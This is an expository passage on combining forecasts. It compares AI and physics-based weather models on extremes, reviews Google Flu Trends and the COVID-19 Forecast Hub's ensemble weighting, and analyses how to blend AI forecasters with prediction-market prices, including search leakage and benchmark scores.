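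HRES must have had some other advantage. For heat, it forecast about 50 percent more records than occurred, which improves its score when only record days are counted. For cold and wind, it forecast about the right number, so it may have had better information, or the learned models may have been too cautious even for average forecasts. HRES may also have benefited from the reference data, which come from ECMWF's own physics-based system. A real weakness in the learned models is still plausibly part of the explanation.

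An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), turned each single forecast into a set of probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models for extremes in most settings. However, the correction used the same outcomes as the test, so the results measure how much information the forecasts contain, whereas a forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier extremes.

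### Newer models that forecast probabilities

Comparing ensembles avoids the problem of different targets, because both kinds of model then forecast probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for heat in 2022. The comparison includes both the raw ensemble and a version with a statistical correction fitted to the ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the reduction in the Brier score for record heat three days ahead, and how often a record was hotter than every ensemble member across lead times of up to five days.

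| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

On record days, the average of the raw physics-based ensemble was off by 2.8 to 4.1 degrees, depending on lead time, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 degrees for the learned and corrected ensembles. A simple correction therefore removed most of the physics-based ensemble's outright misses, but it also made the ensemble overestimate the probability of records. A service that compares a learned model with an uncorrected physics-based one will give the learned model too much weight.

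The result also depends on which estimate of the actual weather is used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate, which contained 795,818 record cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned models did better than the raw ensemble during the day on some measures, but worse at forecasting the occurrence of records at midnight Greenwich time. The learned models also did better when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though the gains were smaller. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10 percent at three days and 19 percent at three and a half days.

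This is good evidence that the physics-based ensemble no longer leads on record heat, and it contradicts the simplest reading of the earlier study. But it covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place, unlike extreme rain and wind. Weather that sets a record since 1979 in one place may be ordinary elsewhere in the training data, so these tests can't show how a model performs when that data lacks a whole type of event.

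### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created that situation on purpose. They trained one version of the learned model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, and a second without the times when a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 or above) was active, which removed a quarter of the data. To control for the smaller amount of data, they trained a third version with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms left in. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the strongest class.

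The versions trained on strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' intensity. The version trained without strong storms predicted normal intensification until a storm approached the strongest level in its training data, then predicted almost none. When a forecast started from a storm already beyond that level, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

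All the versions forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. A forecaster relying on an ordinary test would therefore have given the failing version the same weight as the others. The forecaster could have found the problem only by testing that version on the type of storm missing from its training data, or by checking what the data lacked.

Some knowledge did carry over between regions. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the model could still forecast many storms in that ocean that were stronger than any it had trained on there. Powerful storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because they get their energy in a different way. Zhang and colleagues cite GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 as a similar case. An event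 is thus new to a model only if nothing in the model's training data works the same way, and local records aren't enough to determine that.

FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the newest ensembles. Sun and colleagues expect similar models to fail in the same way because they learn similarly.

### Pooling two ensembles

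NOAA's hybrid system, HGEFS, combines its two ensembles by pooling 31 learned members with 31 physics-based ones into one ensemble of 62. If 3 learned members and 12 physics-based ones predict a flood, the hybrid's probability of a flood is 15/62, or 24 percent. Because every member counts equally, the weight w is 0.5 for every place, variable and type of weather.

NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the hybrid consistently outperformed both of its parts in initial testing. This is expected when two ensembles have similar skill and partly independent errors, conditions that also make equal weights hard to improve on. The errors are only partly independent because the learned ensemble starts from the physics-based one's initial states. The hybrid's success doesn't show that 0.5 is the best weight, since many other weights might also have beaten both parts.

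Pooling gives some protection on extreme days. An outcome can exceed all 62 members only if it exceeds every member of both ensembles, so the hybrid can't miss more records outright than the better of the two. But pooling can weaken a good warning. If the physics-based ensemble correctly gives a 60 percent chance of a flood and the learned one gives none, the hybrid gives 30 percent, which may be too low to trigger an evacuation. A service that already runs the physics-based ensemble needs only about 9 percent more computing to add the learned members.

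### Hurricane forecasts

How much to rely on a learned model for hurricanes depends on whether the forecaster wants the storm's path or its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ensemble forecasts of tropical cyclones from 2025. The learned model WeatherNext 2 gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast, another learned model, did so for 78 percent. Both underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average.

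The learned models underestimate storm winds at least partly because the grid of their training data, at roughly 28 kilometres, is too coarse to represent peak winds. Alet, Andersson and colleagues fixed much of this in WeatherNext Cyclones by also training it on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). The model forecast intensity more accurately than HAFS, NOAA's specialised high-resolution hurricane model.

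WeatherNext Cyclones was also better at predicting where storms would go. Over 2023 and 2024, its average position error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. If the root-mean-square errors of WeatherNext Cyclones and the ECMWF ensemble have the same ratio as their average errors, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the Bates–Granger formula gives WeatherNext Cyclones a weight of 0.90. NOAA's even split would be a poor rule for this pair, because its squared error would be about 30 percent higher than that of WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

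Google has published the model's forecasts in real time since June 2025, and staff of the US National Hurricane Center co-wrote the study. Hurricane forecasters use the learned model as one of several inputs. Their main guidance is a consensus, which is an average of several models, sometimes weighted, and they make the final forecast themselves. Alet and colleagues report that adding WeatherNext Cyclones to a weighted consensus improved it substantially. A version of the model that ran live during the 2025 season also had lower track errors than the alternatives in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific.

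That live test is stronger evidence than a comparison on old storms, because nobody could adjust the model after learning the outcomes. But the researchers retrained the model for each test year on data through the end of the previous year, so the results apply to a model that its developers keep up to date. An older version might do worse.

### One weight for ordinary and extreme days

A weight fitted to average skill hardly responds to rare events. Suppose that on ordinary days a learned model has a squared error of 1 and a physics-based model 1.25, with a correlation of 0.5. On record days the errors are 16 and 9, and the average product of the two errors is 8. If one day in 1,100 sets a record, as with the heat records of 2020, the best weight depends on how much each record day counts:

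| Importance of a record day | Best w | Blend's error, ordinary days | Blend's error, record days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as any other day | 0.61 | 0.83 | 11.1 |
| 100 times as much | 0.40 | 0.88 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.17 | 1.05 | 8.9 |

When every day counts equally, the record days change the weight only in the third decimal place, even though the learned model is much worse on them. Counting each record day 1,000 times changes the weight to 0.17, which may be right for a dangerous heatwave. It cuts the error on record days by a fifth but raises it by about 26 percent on the other 1,099 days.

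A service could avoid this trade-off with a gate that sets the weight by type of situation. It has to define each type from what forecasters know when they issue the forecast, such as "days when either ensemble gives at least a 10 percent chance of a record" rather than "days that set a record". Scoring every such day, whether or not a record is set, also counts the false alarms. The score should reflect how much misses and false alarms each harm the people who use the forecast.

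One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells, so the 162,751 heat records may represent far fewer independent tests. A category with only a few storms or heatwaves should keep a weight close to the overall one. The service should also check the results against station readings.

Frequent upgrades make all of this harder, since a new version starts with no record. Learned models take little enough computing that developers can build one quickly by running the new version on years of past weather, if they train a separate copy for each season using only earlier data, as Alet and colleagues did.

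## The record of disease and event forecasting

Disease forecasters have much less data to learn from than weather services do. An epidemic wave can last for months, so even a long record may contain only a few waves. Official counts also arrive late and often change afterwards. Forecasters can always make a simple forecast, however, by repeating the latest official figure.

### Google Flu Trends

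The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of doctor visits are for flu-like illness, but only after each week has ended. Google Flu Trends estimated that share sooner, from the searches people typed into Google. This is its history as told by Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | Training period; engineers choose 45 variables from 50 million search queries |
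| 2007–2008 | Test on new data; average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures |
| 2009 | The model misses the swine flu outbreak, and Google expands it to about 160 variables |
| August 2011 – September 2013 | Estimates are too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50 percent |
| 2013 and 2014 | Two more updates |
| 2015 | Google shuts the service down |

The correlation of 0.97 was weaker evidence than it looked, because correlation does not measure bias. Estimates that are always double the true figure correlate with it perfectly. The model was also opaque to outsiders, even though it was a plain weighted sum, because Google never published the search terms it relied on.

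Lazer (2014), in *Mistaken Analysis*, blames the failure partly on Google's assumption that the relationship between flu searches and flu stayed constant even as the search technology changed. In 2011 Google started suggesting extra search terms, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Google itself probably caused much of this shift in the relationship between inputs and outcomes while improving a different product.

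Overfitting was another likely cause. With 50 million queries and only 1,152 data points to match, many queries would fit by luck. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up from Lazer's research group, adds that the engineers chose not to use earlier CDC reports or seasonal patterns. The model's errors were therefore predictable. If the estimate was too high one week, the next week's was usually too high as well, and subtracting recent errors could have improved the estimates.

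The group also tested whether the model was still worth using. Over the test period, the model's average error was 0.486 percentage points, 56 percent larger than the 0.311 for a projection from older CDC figures and the time of year. Adding Google's estimates to that projection, along with a correction for their recent errors, cut the projection's error by 25 percent, to 0.232. Google could have kept the service useful by combining its estimates with the official data.

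### A rule that uses one number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simpler forecast they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits that are for flu will equal the CDC's latest weekly figure. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic's average error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38.

That comparison used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as first released, the error was 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for the model, a smaller gap but still a large one. A regression on the same single number the rule used had an error of 0.24.

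The rule did well because it adapts within a week. When swine flu arrived in the summer, the rule followed the new figures, while Google's model had been trained to associate flu with winter. But the rule is always late and can't predict a peak. If flu rises by 20 percent a week, last week's figure is 17 percent too low, and a forecast for four weeks ahead would be 52 percent too low.

Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agrees that forecasters should always test complex models against simple rules, but doubts that simplicity makes forecasts accurate. She raises adaptability as another possible explanation. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report a result that supports her doubt. A rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier is as simple as the recency rule, but its error was 0.73, almost twice Google's.

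This famous failure shows that a model can match a year of new data almost perfectly and later be wrong in the same direction for two years. It can't show how often that happens, since people retell the story because the model failed. It also can't show how much each cause contributed, because the model, the search engine and its users were all changing.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasting methods, in which the complex methods raised error by an average of 27 percent. The review predates the learned weather models, which beat physics-based ones on most ordinary days, so its average is weak evidence about current opaque models.

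### Trained and untrained weights in the COVID-19 hub

During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the CDC. The forecasts covered reported cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub chose its method for combining them. The benchmark was again the recency rule, with a range of uncertainty that widened for later weeks.

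The *untrained* methods gave every team equal weight and took either the mean or the median of the forecasts. The *trained* methods chose the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted them by

**weight ∝ e^(−θ × relative score)**

The relative score is 1 for a team that did as well as the benchmark, and lower is better. Each week the hub set θ to the value that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. At θ = 0, all ten teams count equally. At θ = 5, a team that scored 0.6 gets about 4.5 times the weight of one that scored 0.9.

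Ray and colleagues developed these methods on forecasts made up to April 2021. They then settled on a few methods before testing them on forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. They fitted the weights only to figures available at the time, because states later revised their counts and the revisions could change which team looked best.

For deaths, the trained weights did better in both periods, and the trained median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. A few teams had steady records. Deaths are easier to forecast because reported cases rise and fall first, so a good model can use them to predict when deaths will change direction.

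For cases, the trained weights came out ahead in the first period and behind in the second. Forecasters had no comparable early signal for cases, so the teams with the best recent scores were often just extending the latest trend. The problem got worse when one strong team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021. The trained method had done well for months with that team, and the weight then moved to a team with a less stable record on cases.

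In July 2021, that team was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. The trained method therefore gave the team more weight, just as its accuracy fell sharply. The team kept predicting growth as the wave began to subside, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with another team in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

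Slow reaction explains part of this, since nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed. But a faster method would also have had trouble. Ray and colleagues calculated each week's best weights in hindsight and found that they were only weakly related to the next week's. Recent accuracy was a poor guide because a model that expects growth does well during a rise and badly at the peak, whatever its overall quality. They suggest letting the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend, which would require a record covering several waves.

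In January 2022 the hub tried limiting the weight of any single team. On past case forecasts, a limit of 0.2 or 0.3 gave large improvements, mostly near the peaks. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or more made little difference. A limit of 0.1, which gives all ten teams equal weight, didn't help with either. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3. These results are weaker evidence than the main test, because the hub chose the limit after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

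In Europe, the trained methods did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths, despite their success with deaths elsewhere. About half of the European teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best left many countries with very few forecasts to combine.

The most consistent result was that the median of the teams' forecasts was safer than the mean. Teams occasionally submitted absurd numbers because of software errors or faulty data, and one such forecast could ruin the mean. A forecaster with only two models can't get this protection, because the median of two numbers is their mean.

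### Markets and crowds as the trusted forecast

The usual baseline for forecasting elections, wars and interest-rate decisions is a crowd forecast or a prediction market. If a market contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of 36 cents implies a probability of roughly 36 percent. The price combines the judgments of many traders whose reasons nobody can list, so it isn't a simple model.

People trust such forecasts because of a long public record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Traders also have a reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

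Trust in a market is different from a hydrologist's trust in HBV, the model that Norway's flood forecasters use, because nobody can inspect a market to work out how it would handle a new kind of event. For deciding how much weight to give it, a market is more like a second opaque model with a longer record.

### Blending an AI forecast with a market price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a language model adds to a market. Ten copies of the model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising model then runs further searches to settle their disagreements. Because language models tend to stay too close to 50 percent, a final step multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns 70 percent into 81 percent.

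The main test used 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025. The system forecast each one on five dates, which made 1,610 questions. Alur and colleagues then fitted the weight that minimized the Brier score. They also used a smaller set of market questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters.

| Test | Questions | Market alone | AI alone | Blend | Weight on the AI (95% interval) |
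|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 1,610 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) |
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |

In the larger test, the AI was less accurate than the market but still received a third of the weight, and the blend improved on the market by about 4 percent. The credibility section's formula, w = 1/2 + advantage/(2G), explains why. The AI's advantage was −0.015, so a weight of 0.33 implies that G, the average squared gap between the two forecasts, was about 0.045. The forecasts therefore typically differed by about 21 percentage points, and differences that large can contain useful information even when the market is usually closer.

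The 1,610 questions are closer to 322 independent cases, because the five forecasts for each market share one outcome. The intervals are too narrow if they treat those five forecasts as independent. All the markets also settled within about seven weeks, which limits the evidence further. The two tests gave very different weights, so the weight of 0.33 applies to one system on one type of market and isn't a general rule for AI forecasts.

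### Leaked answers and shared prices

A test on past events can go wrong if the AI's searches turn up the answer. For example, a search for old news about a company's share price may return an article updated after the event. Alur and colleagues used another language model to look for these leaks and checked 502 of its verdicts by hand. They estimated that about 1.65 percent of search results revealed something from after the forecast date.

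Even a few leaked answers can raise the fitted weight. Suppose the true weight is 0.33, as in the larger test, and the AI learns the answers to some typical questions and predicts them perfectly. The fitted weight rises to 0.36 if answers leak for 2 percent of questions, to 0.41 for 5 percent, and to 0.47 for 10 percent. The extra weight would make real forecasts worse, because their answers can't leak before the events happen.

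On ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues replaced the AI's forecast with 50 percent wherever their leak detector had raised at least five flags. Even this harsh test raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. They also had the AI forecast markets that were still open, where leaks are impossible. On the 64 that closed within days, the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. Sixty-four markets are too few to show which was better, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI's skill came mainly from leaks.

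Showing the AI the market price creates a subtler problem, because the AI seems to deserve more credit the further it moves toward that price. Suppose the best blend gives one third of the weight to the AI's independent view and the rest to the market price. If the AI moves halfway toward the price before it reports, its report needs a weight of two thirds to produce the same final forecast. If it moves two thirds of the way, its report needs a weight of 1.

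This may have affected the ForecastBench result. On those questions, the AI scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it. It also scored 0.075 in the blending test, so that test may have used forecasts made with the price. If so, part of the AI's 0.87 weight reflects information from the market, and the weight would be too high for questions that have no market.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines how much the market price helps entrants across ForecastBench. The benchmark shows them a price from ten days before the forecast is due. Its index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for always predicting 50 percent. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better.

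Dominus also tested 527 entries separately against the newer market price from the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. But that test doesn't measure how much weight an AI should get in a blend. The AIA Forecaster, for example, was also less accurate than the market, yet blending the two was more accurate than using the market alone.

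### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. For the first time, a named system (Cassi AI's) also ranked above them on market questions. The institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

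Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to that comparison. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are reasonable. The people in the 2024 round worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its own explanations, the AI had relied heavily on market-based trackers, and an AI that matches the market by reading it adds little to a blend.

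A more direct comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
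| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest season, the team of ten professionals led the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing which bots to combine mattered far more than the remaining gap between people and bots.

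These scores come from traditional forecasting questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says researchers still need to learn how AI accuracy declines on other types of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A weight fitted to traditional questions may not suit these other types.

The weight of 0.33 from spring 2025 is probably out of date even for ordinary questions, because the bots have improved so much since then. If an AI now matched the market's accuracy and its forecasts still typically differed from the market's by 21 points, equal weights would be best and would cut the market's Brier score by about 10 percent. But traders can use the same AI systems. If that shrank the typical gap to 10 points, equal weights would still be best but would cut the score by only about 2 percent.
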